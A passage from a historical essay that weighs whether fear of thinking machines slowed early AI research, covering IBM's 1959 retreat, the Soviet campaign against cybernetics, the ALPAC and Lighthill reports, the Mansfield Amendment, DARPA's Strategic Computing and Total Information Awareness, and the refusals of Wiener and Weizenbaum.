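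In the late 1950s, *The New York Times* and *Scientific American* publicised IBM's game-playing programs. Customers had until then worried about electronic brains in general, and now they could read about particular IBM programs. That would explain why the sales executives became nervous when they did. It would explain the shareholders' complaint equally well, since shareholders could read the same articles.

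Customers' fear does not seem to have decided which projects IBM kept, because the ones that the council says continued were the famous game-playing programs, which would have been the most obvious to cut. Samuel's program beat Robert Nealey, who called himself a checkers master, in 1962. In 1964 Burck found Samuel working as a consultant to IBM's director of research and talking freely about machines that learn. Samuel told him that in twenty years or so businessmen might discuss problems with computers almost as they did with other employees. IBM probably would not have let him say that to *Fortune* if it had been desperate to hide intelligent machines from its customers.

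The survival of Samuel's checkers project counts against the simplest version of the story, in which IBM dropped all its AI research out of fear. But IBM could have kept the games and still dropped the rest for that reason. Checkers was cheap, already public and fairly harmless, while a broad AI program would sooner or later have extended to the work of the managers who ordered computers.

Time-sharing, which lets several people use one computer at once, offers a rough comparison because IBM was slow to adopt it too, though it frightened nobody. McCarthy had been urging it since 1957. By his account, the designer of IBM's next large computer, the System/360, saw no need for special time-sharing hardware, and the company refused to make the changes MIT wanted. MIT turned to General Electric. Watson then told his staff to give MIT anything it asked for, but MIT had already made its choice.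 This dispute was over a product and came several years later, so it can't show why IBM cut research in 1959. But it shows that the company could reject an idea from the same circle of researchers for ordinary commercial reasons, and that losing an important customer could change its mind, though few customers were asking for AI in 1960.

IBM's retreat probably moved AI research elsewhere more than it reduced it. Gelernter went back to physics and Bernstein became a psychiatrist, so the field may have lost two talented people because of IBM's decision. But the most useful product of Gelernter's project was LISP, which was already being developed at MIT. McCarthy had advised the project on handling lists of symbols in Fortran, IBM's programming language. In the summer of 1958 he tried to write a program for differentiation, the operation in calculus that finds a rate of change. To differentiate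 a sum, the program has to differentiate each of its terms, so the function must be able to call itself. Fortran didn't allow that. McCarthy returned to MIT and began work on LISP, which became the main language of AI. Rochester helped him as a visiting professor in 1958–59.

According to Thomas Haigh's *Conjoined Twins*, in Communications of the ACM, AI researchers worked mainly in university computer science departments from the 1960s until the recent boom at firms such as Google. The computers they needed were expensive, which gave any company a reason to leave the work to universities with government money.

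Fear very likely shaped IBM's advertising. It may also have helped turn the company against AI research, but cost and lack of demand explain that decision at least as well, and the researchers' recollections aren't enough to separate these motives.

### The campaign and its later retellings

The effort to calm the public went well beyond IBM and AI. In the summer of 2000 Charles Yood, then a doctoral student in history, found boxes of cartoons, magazine articles and press releases about the fear of computers in IBM's corporate archives. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* reports his finding that the business-machine industry ran a large publicity campaign, including testimony before Congress, to persuade people that computers would not destroy their jobs. IBM joined in with its own advertisements. The Computer History Museum quotes one that ran after IBM's machines had counted votes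 in the 1960 election: "Who won the computer battle last night? You did".

Office workers had some reason to be suspicious. Before buying a computer, a company usually sent in efficiency experts to ask employees exactly what they did all day. In 1961 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that 20 companies had laid off only nine of the 2,800 employees affected by new computers. Yood points out that the figure is a little misleading, because some companies moved people to other departments or waited for women to leave when they married or became pregnant.

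Yood thinks the image of the giant brain was perhaps the biggest reason computers were slow to live up to their promise in offices. But he also says that the machines of the early 1950s were too primitive for most of what salesmen had said they could do, that office decisions were hard to program, and that senior executives didn't want to hand over their data to young computer managers. All this concerns the sale and use of computers, so it doesn't follow that fear had the same effect on research. Writers who assume it did have made the IBM story steadily more dramatic.

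Rozek (2014) gives the most dramatic version in *Old Hephaestus Had A Bot, A.I.A.I.O*, a column for users of IBM computers. Rozek writes that the scientists at Dartmouth announced that machines would be able to do any human job within 20 years, that orders for the 701 then dried up, and that the financial damage led IBM to suspend AI research.

| Account | What IBM did | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
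| McCarthy's recollections | Ended AI research in 1959 and stayed hostile until about 1983 | Worries about sales; otherwise unclear |
| National Research Council | Turned against broad support for AI about 1960, but continued checkers and chess | None |
| NCCU | Suspended its AI projects, adding to nearly a decade of stagnation in the field | Shareholders' complaints and customers' fear |
| Rozek | Suspended AI research after the Dartmouth workshop | Frightened customers stopped ordering the 701 |

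The dates rule out Rozek's version. IBM built only 19 Model 701 computers, and Time reported in March 1955, more than a year before the Dartmouth workshop, that the company had already delivered 19. Customers had moved on to better machines, and Time wrote that 109 of the 129 large computers on order that month were new 704s and 705s. The workshop's supposed announcement is doubtful too. According to McCarthy's *The Dartmouth Conference*, the participants never issued a report, and the prediction attributed to them closely resembles one that Herbert Simon published in the 1960s.

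NCCU makes smaller mistakes in the same direction. It says Samuel left for Europe to join IBM's competitors, although Burck found him at IBM in 1964. It also attributes a decade of stagnation partly to incidents like IBM's, which is hard to reconcile with the growth that ARPA funded in the 1960s.

### Armer's complaint

In September 1960, at about the time of IBM's internal paper, Paul Armer argued at a symposium that negative attitudes had inhibited research. He headed the computing department at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that the US Air Force had set up, where Newell, Simon and a colleague had programmed the Logic Theorist, often called the first AI program. In his paper, *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*, he also quoted a letter to RAND whose writer preferred the label "problem solver".

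Armer was writing in 1960, so his account can't have been invented later to explain an AI winter. He also knew the field and its funders. But he wanted the hostility to stop, which gave him a reason to stress the harm it did. The term "negative attitudes" also covers people who thought machine intelligence impossible as well as people who feared it.

The letter is firmer evidence, but it shows only that at least one person wanted a milder name for the machines. Researchers were cautious about names for other reasons too. When McCarthy and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories edited a book of papers in the 1950s, Shannon rejected any title that hinted at machine intelligence because he didn't want to seem arrogant. They called it *Automata Studies*.

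McCarthy associated such caution with poor research, writing in 1987 that the organisations that resisted the name "artificial intelligence" longest had not contributed much. Newell and Simon were an exception, showing that a group could avoid the alarming name and still do the research. They called their work "complex information processing" for years, and McCarthy himself said that they were further ahead than anybody else at Dartmouth.

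### The Soviet campaign against cybernetics

Soviet scientists had to be much more careful about names. The historian Slava Gerovitch reconstructed their situation from Soviet archives and publications in *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (2002). The trouble began in January 1950, when *Time* put Harvard's Mark III computer on its cover, drawn as a creature in a naval cap, and asked whether man could build a superman. That May, Boris Agapov, the science editor of the newspaper *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, published a reply ridiculing the capitalists' dream of replacing class-conscious workers and soldiers with obedient robots. He counted Norbert Wiener among the charlatans who served them.

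Harsher articles followed. In 1952 the psychologist Mikhail Yaroshevsky wrote in the same newspaper that cybernetics was a "science" of obscurantists. The following year the main Soviet philosophy journal printed an attack titled "Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?", signed only "Materialist". The 1954 edition of an official philosophical dictionary defined cybernetics as a reactionary pseudoscience.

The critics had two main objections. They rejected the claim that brains, machines and societies all work by the same principles of information and feedback. To a Soviet philosopher, this claim reduced thought to mechanics and competed with Marxism as an explanation of society. They also said capitalists would use the machines to get rid of workers who went on strike and soldiers who might refuse to fire.

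Taken literally, the complaint about capitalists combines the fear of misuse with the fear that machines will displace people. Wiener had given a similar warning in 1950, so the Soviet press was denouncing a man who shared one of its stated worries.

Soviet leaders supported the people who built computers, which suggests they did not fear the machines. Sergei Lebedev's team in Kyiv had a small electronic computer working by the end of 1951, and two much larger machines, the BESM and the Strela, were running in Moscow by 1953. The government wanted them for calculations on nuclear weapons and missiles. Officials and engineers called them "mathematical machines", treating them as tools for arithmetic and leaving aside questions about thought. Engineers could study American computers as long as they avoided American philosophy.

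Other subjects survived under similarly careful names. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory, appeared in Russian in 1953 under a title about the statistical theory of transmitting electrical signals, which made it look like radio engineering and hid its connection with cybernetics.

The restrictions probably did slow some research. A mathematician working on missile trajectories had a powerful sponsor and no need to mention the brain. But a physiologist or psychologist who wanted to compare the brain with a machine had no such sponsor, and renaming the work wouldn't help because critics objected to the comparison itself. It is hard to say how much work was lost. The public attacks lasted only about five years, and AI hardly existed as a separate field in the United States before 1956.

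Military scientists led the reversal, which began after Stalin's death in March 1953. Anatoly Kitov, an army officer and computer specialist, had read Wiener's *Cybernetics* in the restricted library of a secret design bureau and decided the critics were wrong. In 1955 he defended cybernetics with Alexei Lyapunov and Sergei Sobolev, a leading mathematician from the nuclear weapons program, in the philosophy journal that had printed the attack by "Materialist". The Academy of Sciences created a council on cybernetics in 1959, headed by Aksel Berg, a radio engineer and admiral. In 1961 the Communist Party's new program listed cybernetics among the sciences that would help build communism.

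Computers had improved during those years, but not in any way that answered the philosophers' objections. The politics, however, had changed. Stalin was dead, and supporters of cybernetics could argue that the United States was gaining a military advantage from it. This fear of a rival country, rather than of the machine, sped up the research.

The campaign used the language of fear, but its motive was ideological, so it is poor evidence that fear of intelligent machines held back research. Once the party approved of cybernetics, researchers in biology, linguistics and economics had good reason to call their work cybernetic, so part of the apparent boom after 1955 was probably only a change of label.

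### The limits of archives and memoirs

Memoirs are best at recording how a decision felt to the people it affected, and are often unreliable about dates and other people's motives. McCarthy warned in his 1987 note that he had consulted no documents and interviewed nobody, adding that "a historian is required for that". He also thought that enthusiasm for AI had probably harmed Rochester's career after 1959. That is hard to reconcile with IBM making Rochester a Fellow, its highest technical rank, in 1967, although he might have risen sooner without that enthusiasm. McCarthy's claim that IBM stayed intolerant of AI until about 1983 depends on what counts as AI, since the company had a major speech recognition project in the 1970s.

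The boxes Yood found prove that somebody at IBM was collecting evidence of public fear, but not that the person who cut the AI budget ever opened them. The internal paper of about 1960 would be much better evidence, but it might not reveal the motive either, since even an executive who disliked thinking machines would probably have argued from sales and costs. IBM's published history doesn't help, because it skips from Samuel's victory in 1962 to a backgammon program in 1992 without mentioning a retreat.

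The Soviet public record is large, but the private one is difficult to interpret. A philosopher who called cybernetics a pseudoscience in 1953 may have believed it, or may have needed a safe subject for an article. Gerovitch found no order from the party leadership to begin the campaign against cybernetics. It seems to have grown as journalists and philosophers adopted the anti-American tone of the time and repeated one another's accusations. Yuri Zhdanov, who ran the Central Committee's science department under Stalin, later recalled that Stalin had opposed modern genetics but not cybernetics.

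Zhdanov had a reputation to protect, but the lack of a document showing Stalin's interest in cybernetics is stronger evidence than a missing document usually is. Stalin personally edited the 1948 speech in which the agronomist Trofim Lysenko announced the party's rejection of genetics, and the marked-up text survives in the archives. If Stalin had taken a similar interest in cybernetics, historians would have had a fair chance of finding some trace of it.

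Archives and memoirs are both weakest on research that nobody started. An IBM engineer who guessed in 1960 that an AI proposal would be unwelcome, and so never wrote one, left no record in the archive and probably had no reason to mention the decision in a memoir.

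## Government funding records: protest, disappointment and privacy

Governments usually leave a better record of their spending than companies do, because officials have to defend it to a committee or legislature. Government budgets are also a good place to look for signs that fear affected early AI research, because the field had few other sponsors.

In the United States, fear of thinking machines and government funding for AI tended to rise and fall together, because predictions of such machines both alarmed workers and attracted sponsors. This timing counts against the simple view that fear held back funding. The fear that machines would displace workers was strongest in the early 1960s. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, notes that President Kennedy called technological unemployment the major domestic challenge of the decade, and that a government bibliography on automation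 listed more than 800 publications from 1956 to 1963. ARPA began funding AI on a large scale at about the same time. By the late 1960s the fear was fading, Garvey writes, because the machines that researchers had promised had not arrived. ARPA lost patience for the same reason.

### The ALPAC report of 1966

Machine translation was the first branch of the field to lose its American sponsors. The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Central Intelligence Agency had funded it for about a decade, mainly to read Russian documents. In April 1964 the three agencies' joint group on language processing set up an advisory committee, ALPAC, under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. The committee's November 1966 report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years, according to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996).

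The committee first asked whether the government needed such machines and decided it didn't. One federal translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. Already, 76% of scientific articles were in English, and a scientist could learn to read the Russian ones in 200 hours or less.

The machines were also slow. The Air Force's system took 109 days to deliver a document, mostly because people had to correct the output and prepare it for printing. Outside translators took at least 65 days. The Air Force could save time and money by leaving the output uncorrected, but the committee assumed that readers would then need twice as long to get through it. Suppose that a human translation costs *h* to produce and a machine translation costs *m*, and that each of *n* readers spends time worth *r* on the human version. The human translation is cheaper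 overall when

h + n × r < m + n × 2r, which simplifies to n > (h − m) ÷ r

On the committee's figures, this happened once a document had more than 20 readers.

These are all technical causes. Translators had the most obvious reason to fear the machines. The committee asked a group of them to correct a computer's translation of part of a Russian book on cybernetics, and collected their opinions. Eight found this harder than translating from scratch, eight found it easier and six noticed little difference. Many complained that the work was tedious, but the committee used their experience only as evidence about cost and quality.

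Pierce was contemptuous of the field rather than afraid of it, because he thought its machines would never work. The National Research Council describes a letter he sent to an acoustics journal in 1969, attacking the mad scientists and "untrustworthy engineers" who thought a computer could learn to follow continuous speech.

Hutchins thinks the committee was right about the quality of the translations but unfair in how it presented them. The committee compared systems working on ordinary scientific text with a 1954 demonstration that only had to handle a few hand-picked sentences, and concluded that the field had gone backwards. It also said the government had spent $20 million on machine translation and related subjects. That sum included the committee's own expenses and probably a lot of computer equipment, and Hutchins puts the actual spending on American translation research at $12 million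 to $13 million.

Writers have blamed the report for some closures it didn't cause. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had already ended in 1962, and Georgetown University's had received no money after 1963. Wayne State University carried on until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. The damage to the subject's reputation may have lasted longest. Hutchins writes that for years an interest in machine translation was "something to keep quiet about", and here too the reason was something other than fear of the technology.

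### The Mansfield Amendment

Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, thought American universities had come to depend too much on the military. By his figures, the Defense Department's budget request for 1970 included $311 million for the kind of basic research universities do, while the NSF, a civilian agency, would have $277 million. His amendment barred the department from funding research without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

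Sources disagree about the amendment's date. The National Research Council says it became law on 19 November 1969 as part of the defence authorization act for 1970. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, dates a similar ban to 1973 and says that ARPA then became DARPA. The earlier date is right for the amendment. *New U.S. Law May Limit Harvard Defense Research* (Southwick, 3 October 1969) quotes the same wording from a bill that had passed the Senate and was about to go before the House. The name change doesn't support 1973 either, since *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980* (Skinner, 2012) dates it to 1972.

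The strict wording lasted less than a year. Members of the House thought narrow ideas of relevance were harming basic research, and in 1970 Congress compromised. A project now needed only "a potential relationship to a military function or operation", and the Secretary of Defense would decide whether it had one. Mansfield said he would rather have had no amendment at all. He had a point, since a secretary who wanted to support research on chess could easily argue that it was relevant to military planning.

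The amendment grew out of Vietnam War protesters' objections to military influence over universities. It had little to do with fear of AI, and it applied to physics and chemistry as much as to computing. Southwick reported that it could end most of Harvard's defence grants, which had come to $4.2 million the year before. Skinner attributes the pressure on AI budgets to doubts about defence spending that followed America's defeat in Vietnam. But the amendment passed more than five years before Saigon fell, so opposition to the ongoing war better explains the rule itself.

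The protesters wanted universities to do less for the military, but the amendment had nearly the opposite effect on AI. Congress told the military to fund only research it could use, and did not give civilian agencies enough money to take over the rest. The NSF took on several of the Defense Department's programs in basic computer science, but its director, William McElroy, said that projects displaced by the amendment would have to compete with all other proposals. In physics, the NSF planned to spend only 3.6% more in 1971 than in 1969, which was less than inflation. AI researchers who wanted to keep their ARPA grants were therefore better off explaining how their work would help the armed forces.

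The National Research Council reports that Lawrence Roberts, who took over ARPA's computing office in 1969, and his successors had to justify AI by its immediate usefulness to the military. Researchers had been used to choosing their own problems, but ARPA now wanted interim reports and results it could show to others. Some members of Congress also began asking why the government was paying for research on chess and checkers, much as IBM's shareholders had asked a decade earlier.

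Roberts might have tightened control even without the amendment, because he created a formal AI program with its own budget line, which had to be defended. The council treats the amendment as reinforcing a change already under way. Since Congress had softened the wording by the end of 1970, the amendment probably mattered most because it made officials cautious, and they could go on demanding military relevance long after the law had stopped requiring it.

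The protests also did little to keep the military off campus in the long run. *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* appeared in *Science for the People*, a magazine by left-wing scientists who opposed military research. By its account, the controversy began to fade in the mid-1970s, when activists turned to causes such as nuclear power. Federal support for research was falling in real terms and scientists needed money, so the Pentagon found it easy to rebuild its ties with universities.

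### The Lighthill report

In Britain, the Science Research Council gave a large grant in the 1960s to help set up Edinburgh University's department of machine intelligence, which Donald Michie ran. By the early 1970s the council was worried that British AI was not delivering what researchers had promised, according to *Brain boxes*, a Royal Society article (Bushell, 2025). Edinburgh and Sussex, the two main centres, were also asking for expensive American computers. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked the mathematician Sir James Lighthill to review the field. Lighthill finished his report in July 1972, and the council published it the following year with several replies.

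Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, approved of research on practical automation and on computer models that helped biologists and psychologists study the brain. He thought much less of the work meant to connect the two, which he called "Building Robots". The term covered machines or programs that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job, for example by playing games or stacking coloured blocks.

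Lighthill's main technical argument concerned the combinatorial explosion. A program that reasons from a store of facts may have to consider how they combine, and the number of combinations grows far faster than the number of facts. Ten facts can form about a thousand different groups, and thirty can form more than a billion. Each added fact doubles the number of groups, so a faster computer soon falls behind. Programs could handle this only when people gave them detailed knowledge of a particular problem, and Lighthill concluded that most of the intelligence then came from the programmers. After about 25 years of work, the best chess programs played like a decent member of an English county club.

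He also pointed out that ordinary engineering often worked better. An automatic landing system built with conventional control technology could already land a large airliner more safely than a human pilot, with a failure rate below one in ten million.

Michie had reason to find Lighthill's report insulting, but nothing in it suggests that Lighthill thought robots were dangerous. He had plenty of opportunity to express fear. Respected scientists had written to tell him that AI was another step in evolution and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000, but he quoted these predictions as examples of the field's habit of promising too much. He cited *Frankenstein* as evidence that people find robots fascinating. He also passed on a theory, which he admitted was highly uncertain, that men build robots to make up for being unable to have babies.

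Jon Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) reinterprets the affair using Lighthill's and Michie's private papers, which might reveal motives that the public report left out. Agar found that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, so his dislike of general-purpose robots was nothing new. He also found that the council had steered Lighthill early on, although the report was supposed to be independent. Haigh goes further, saying that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory.

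The laboratory's senior members had quarrelled over administration and access to computers, and the psychologist Richard Gregory had left in 1970. In a letter that Agar quotes, written ten years after his report, Lighthill told the head of the council's successor that the atmosphere the report created had allowed the university to move Michie "to the sidelines". The private reasons were less respectable than the published ones, but they concerned money, usefulness and a difficult colleague. Nothing in Lighthill's letter suggests that he feared intelligent machines.

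Bushell says that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after Lighthill's report. Some people in the field had agreed with the report. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a chemist who had moved to Edinburgh to study the brain, wrote in his reply that AI was mainly valuable for what it showed about human thought. He called this work "cognitive science" and welcomed the change of direction that followed the report. In 1974 he moved to Sussex, where he later worked on computer vision. In 1982 two Cambridge academics, one of whom had backed Lighthill a decade earlier, recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

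### Was there a first AI winter?

The AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, grew faster during the supposed first AI winter than before it. Popular histories often say that ALPAC, the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report together brought on this winter, which they date from 1974 to 1980. Haigh tested this account by counting the group's members. It had 1,241 in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and about 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership grew by about 19% a year before the supposed winter and by about 23% a year during it. The association as a whole grew by less than 50% over the nine years, and by the end one in eleven of its members belonged to the AI group.

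Joining a society takes little commitment, and a programmer who paid for a newsletter was not necessarily doing research. The membership count also does not measure grants. The National Research Council reports that ARPA's AI funding for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon did not "cease or even diminish much", although it gives no yearly figures for the 1970s.

Researchers at the time remembered harsher cuts. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Garvey quotes, said ARPA cut contracts worth two million dollars a year to almost nothing because researchers had promised too much and then promised even more in their next proposals. Both accounts could be true, since ARPA could end particular contracts while keeping its total payments to the three laboratories fairly steady. It did let its speech understanding program lapse in 1976, and it moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research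 Institute, a major centre outside those three.

Another reason for the gloomy memories, Haigh suggests, is that any slowdown hit hardest at a few famous laboratories, whose staff were the most likely to write memoirs and give speeches. Someone teaching AI for the first time at a smaller university in 1977 may have had an excellent decade, but historians were less likely to interview them.

Lighthill's influence in the United States is also uncertain. His report raised enough questions there that the Defense Department set up its own panel, which included leading AI researchers and shared some of his doubts. The historian James Fleck thought Lighthill's report and the panel's helped move money away from robotics, but the AI researcher Saul Amarel said of Lighthill's report, "it didn't affect this country".

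The AI winter after the 1980s is much easier to see. Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. The decline followed the collapse of the market for expert systems. Haigh attributes that collapse to buyers' disappointment with the systems.

In the 1970s, American AI research probably shifted towards applied work and slowed in a few places, while the field as a whole kept growing. British research suffered more. Disappointment with results explains most of the cuts, and the political fear behind the Mansfield Amendment was about military influence on universities.

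### Fear of Japan and the Strategic Computing program

A different fear, of Japanese competition, brought a great deal of money into AI in the 1980s. At a conference in Tokyo in 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year, $500 million effort to build new computers and AI software. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a leading advocate of expert systems, gave an invited speech there in which he praised the plan and called for more international cooperation. Back in the United States, Garvey writes, he toured computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about the project.

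In 1983 Feigenbaum published the warning as a book, *The Fifth Generation*, with Pamela McCorduck, the historian of AI. They argued that knowledge was becoming more valuable than raw materials and that Japan, which had few raw materials, meant to dominate the trade in knowledge. They warned that the United States might end up as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". They proposed that America start a large national project of its own, which they called essential to the country's defence.

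The threat was smaller than they made it sound. Garvey points out that the Japanese project was mostly basic research and included no plans for commercial products. Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT AI researcher and critic of the field, reviewed the book that year and noticed that the Japanese ambitions closely resembled Simon and Newell's 1958 predictions of what American machines would soon achieve. If the Americans had been wrong then, he saw little reason to believe the same claims from Tokyo.

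But the warning helped win funding. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing program, planned to cost $1 billion over ten years. It promised the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots, the Army a self-driving vehicle and the Navy a system for managing air battles. Feigenbaum said in a 2007 interview that the book "definitely helped sell that project". He was not a neutral witness, and the book could have helped sell the program without causing it. Still, the stories about cuts lack this kind of evidence, in which a participant says outright that he used fear to influence a budget.

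Other governments reacted too. The European Community started a $1.5 billion information technology program, and Britain, ten years after the Lighthill report, began one worth about $500 million.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck feared a rival, worrying that Japan would have intelligent machines and the United States would not. None of the three fears about AI leads to that worry. Someone who expected such machines to escape human control would have wanted both countries to slow down. ARPA itself also began as a response to a rival, when the Defense Department created it in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik.

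The National Research Council gives the federal figures for AI research, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Basic research | Applied research, including Strategic Computing | Total | Total without Strategic Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 44.1 | 61.5 | 105.6 | 56.6 |
| 1985 | 63.1 | 94 | 157.1 | 94.1 |
| 1986 | 81.5 | 170.5 | 252 | 136 |
| 1987 | 85.5 | 171.5 | 257 | 165 |
| 1988 | 86 | 188 | 274 | 159 |

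Total spending rose by $168 million in four years, but only about $66 million of the increase went to Strategic Computing. The other $102 million went to AI research outside the program. Feigenbaum's campaign may have helped increase that funding too, since it won support among congressional staff. But expert systems were also starting to sell, which gave officials a reason to spend more regardless of the campaign. The figures don't show how much each influence contributed, partly because they start in 1984, when Strategic Computing was already running.

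The funding records show that applied research rose from 58% of the total to 69%. Spending on basic research still nearly doubled, with much of the increase coming from outside the Defense Department, whose share of basic research funding fell from 73% to 59%. About 60% of Strategic Computing's money went to companies, and more than 20 of its 30 prime contractors in AI and software were established defence firms. Some computer scientists protested against the program. Fear of Japan had pushed AI further towards military applications, a shift that the Mansfield Amendment had started, and this time with much more money.

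### Total Information Awareness and LifeLog

Congress once cut off a program that used AI methods because it feared how officials would use them. In January 2002, four months after the 11 September attacks, DARPA set up an Information Awareness Office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser to President Reagan. Its main project, Total Information Awareness, was meant to search large collections of records for patterns that might reveal a terrorist plot. Poindexter spoke of using travel, financial and medical records, among others. The office also paid for research on recognising people at a distance and on translating foreign speech and text.

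The public learned about the project in the autumn of 2002, and many people hated it because they feared it would be misused. A government that could search everybody's purchases and journeys could watch its critics as easily as terrorists. Poindexter was poorly placed to reassure them, because a jury had convicted him in 1990 of lying to Congress about secret arms sales to Iran, although an appeals court later overturned the verdict. The office's first emblem, an eye on top of a pyramid looking out over the globe, added to the distrust.

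Critics also doubted that the system would work, because terrorists are so rare. Suppose that a country of 300 million people contains 3,000 terrorists, and that a program correctly flags 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everybody else. It would flag 2,970 terrorists and about 300,000 innocent people, so about 99 of every 100 people on its list would be innocent. This problem gave legislators a technical reason to oppose the project. It also strengthened the privacy objection, because the innocent people flagged would be investigated.

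In February 2003 Congress barred the government from using the system on Americans without congressional approval and demanded a report on the project's effects on privacy. DARPA delivered the report in May and renamed the project Terrorism Information Awareness, but in July the Senate still voted to deny it any money. Later that month Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan revealed that Poindexter's office was also planning an online market where people could bet on events such as assassinations. Poindexter resigned in August. In September Congress closed the office and ended the project's funding.

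The betting market was a separate scandal that probably made the office harder to save. But the Senate had voted before the scandal broke, and Congress had imposed its limits five months before that, so privacy concerns explain the ban better than embarrassment over the market does.

Congress let DARPA keep four of the office's projects, including the one on foreign speech and text, a descendant of the machine translation that ALPAC had dismissed in 1966. It also allowed other agencies to use some of the tools for foreign intelligence, with the details in a classified annex. In February 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two of the most important pieces had moved to a research group at the National Security Agency (NSA), and that some of the same contractors were still working on them. The prototype of the main system had been renamed Basketball, and a set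 of tools to help analysts and officials anticipate terrorist attacks had been renamed Topsail.

This displacement may have left the critics worse off. Harris wrote in *The New York Times* in 2012 that the NSA had adopted many of Poindexter's ideas but left out two: software that would hide people's identities until a court allowed officials to see them, and a log that would show whether the system was catching innocent Americans. When fear of misuse ended the public project, it also ended some of the research on preventing misuse.

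LifeLog, another DARPA project of 2003, was smaller and ended more quietly. It would have recorded nearly everything a volunteer did, including e-mails, phone calls, television viewing and movements, so that software could find patterns in that person's life. DARPA hoped computer assistants could use the record to learn what their owners needed. Civil liberties groups thought the technology would work just as well for spying on people. DARPA dropped the project in January 2004, before the research had properly begun, and a spokeswoman told *Wired News* only that there had been "a change in priorities".

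Technical failure is an unlikely explanation, because almost nothing had been built. Congress had closed the Information Awareness Office four months earlier, and DARPA had good reason to avoid another argument about privacy. Fear of public criticism is therefore the most likely reason, but the evidence is circumstantial.

Related research continued anyway. Later in 2004, DARPA was planning a system to record what soldiers saw and did on patrol, which raised fewer objections than recording civilians. Microsoft researchers were already building a digital archive of one colleague's life. DARPA also kept funding a separate project on software assistants, led by SRI International. SRI later turned part of that work into a company called Siri, which Apple bought in 2010.

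## Researchers who refused or changed their work

Researchers who refuse work on moral grounds usually say so in public, which often sets back their careers. This makes their motives easier to identify than those behind decisions recorded in budgets and company archives, where a complaint about money can conceal fear. But it is hard to tell how a refusal affected the research, because one person's absence seldom makes a visible difference to a whole field, and much depends on who did the work instead.

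### Norbert Wiener's missile paper

Norbert Wiener refused when a scientist working on guided missiles asked for a copy of a paper Wiener had written for the government during the war. *The Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter of refusal in January 1947 as "A Scientist Rebels". Wiener (1947) wrote that scholars customarily gave scientific information to anybody who seriously wanted it, but that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that doing so was "not a necessarily innocent act". He did not expect to publish any more work "which may do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists". He also refused to attend a symposium on computers because the military was sponsoring it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Wiener, Norbert*.

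The missile engineers lost very little from Wiener's refusal. He pointed out in his letter that the paper belonged to a government organisation, and that the man requesting it was free to ask there. The paper was probably Wiener's 1942 report on predicting the path of a moving target from imperfect measurements, which he published as a book in 1949. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in the American socialist newspaper *Labor Action*, called the refusal honourable but of limited use, and admitted that some of Wiener's critics had the better logic.

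Wiener soon made a similar point in a passage of *Cybernetics* reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (1948). He wrote that scientists could not suppress the new machines, and that trying to would only leave their development to the most irresponsible engineers. He recommended explaining the machines to the public and working on subjects far from war, such as physiology. He did both, and later worked on devices for deaf people and amputees. His fear of misuse changed the direction of his own research but did not stop missile research.

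### Joseph Weizenbaum's case against speech recognition

Weizenbaum argued that nobody should work on speech projects, though he had none of his own to give up. He had become famous for ELIZA, a mid-1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. ELIZA understood nothing, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* recounts that her reaction alarmed him. Some psychiatrists' plans to use such programs on patients disgusted him.

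In 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum published *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Its introduction, reprinted in the magazine Computers and People (1976), argues that computers ought not to do certain tasks, even if they can. Weizenbaum thought computer psychotherapy was wrong in itself, but his objections to speech recognition were mostly about who would pay for it and what they would do with it. A University of St Andrews lecture slide lists these objections: the machines might be too expensive even for a large hospital, the Navy might use them to control ships by voice, and somebody would use them to monitor telephones.

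The argument about telephones was the strongest of the three. A government that taps telephones needs people to listen, and no government can afford enough listeners to follow everyone. A machine that understood speech could discard the dull conversations and pass on transcripts of the rest. The shortage of listeners had protected people's privacy without any law, and speech recognition would end that protection.

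John McCarthy, by then head of Stanford's AI laboratory, attacked the book in a review. He called the idea that the Defense Department was paying for speech research in order to listen to telephone calls "biased, baseless, false". In *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976), Weizenbaum denied having said that. He had written that the program's main sponsor saw it as a step towards a fully automated battlefield and, separately, that governments would use speech recognition for snooping once they had it. That prediction could still be true even if McCarthy was right about the sponsor's intentions.

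Weizenbaum had some evidence for it too. *The New York Times* reported in August 1975 that the NSA was intercepting nearly all cable, telex and other non-telephone messages leaving the United States and sorting them by computer. He thought the NSA left out telephone calls only because computers could not yet follow speech.

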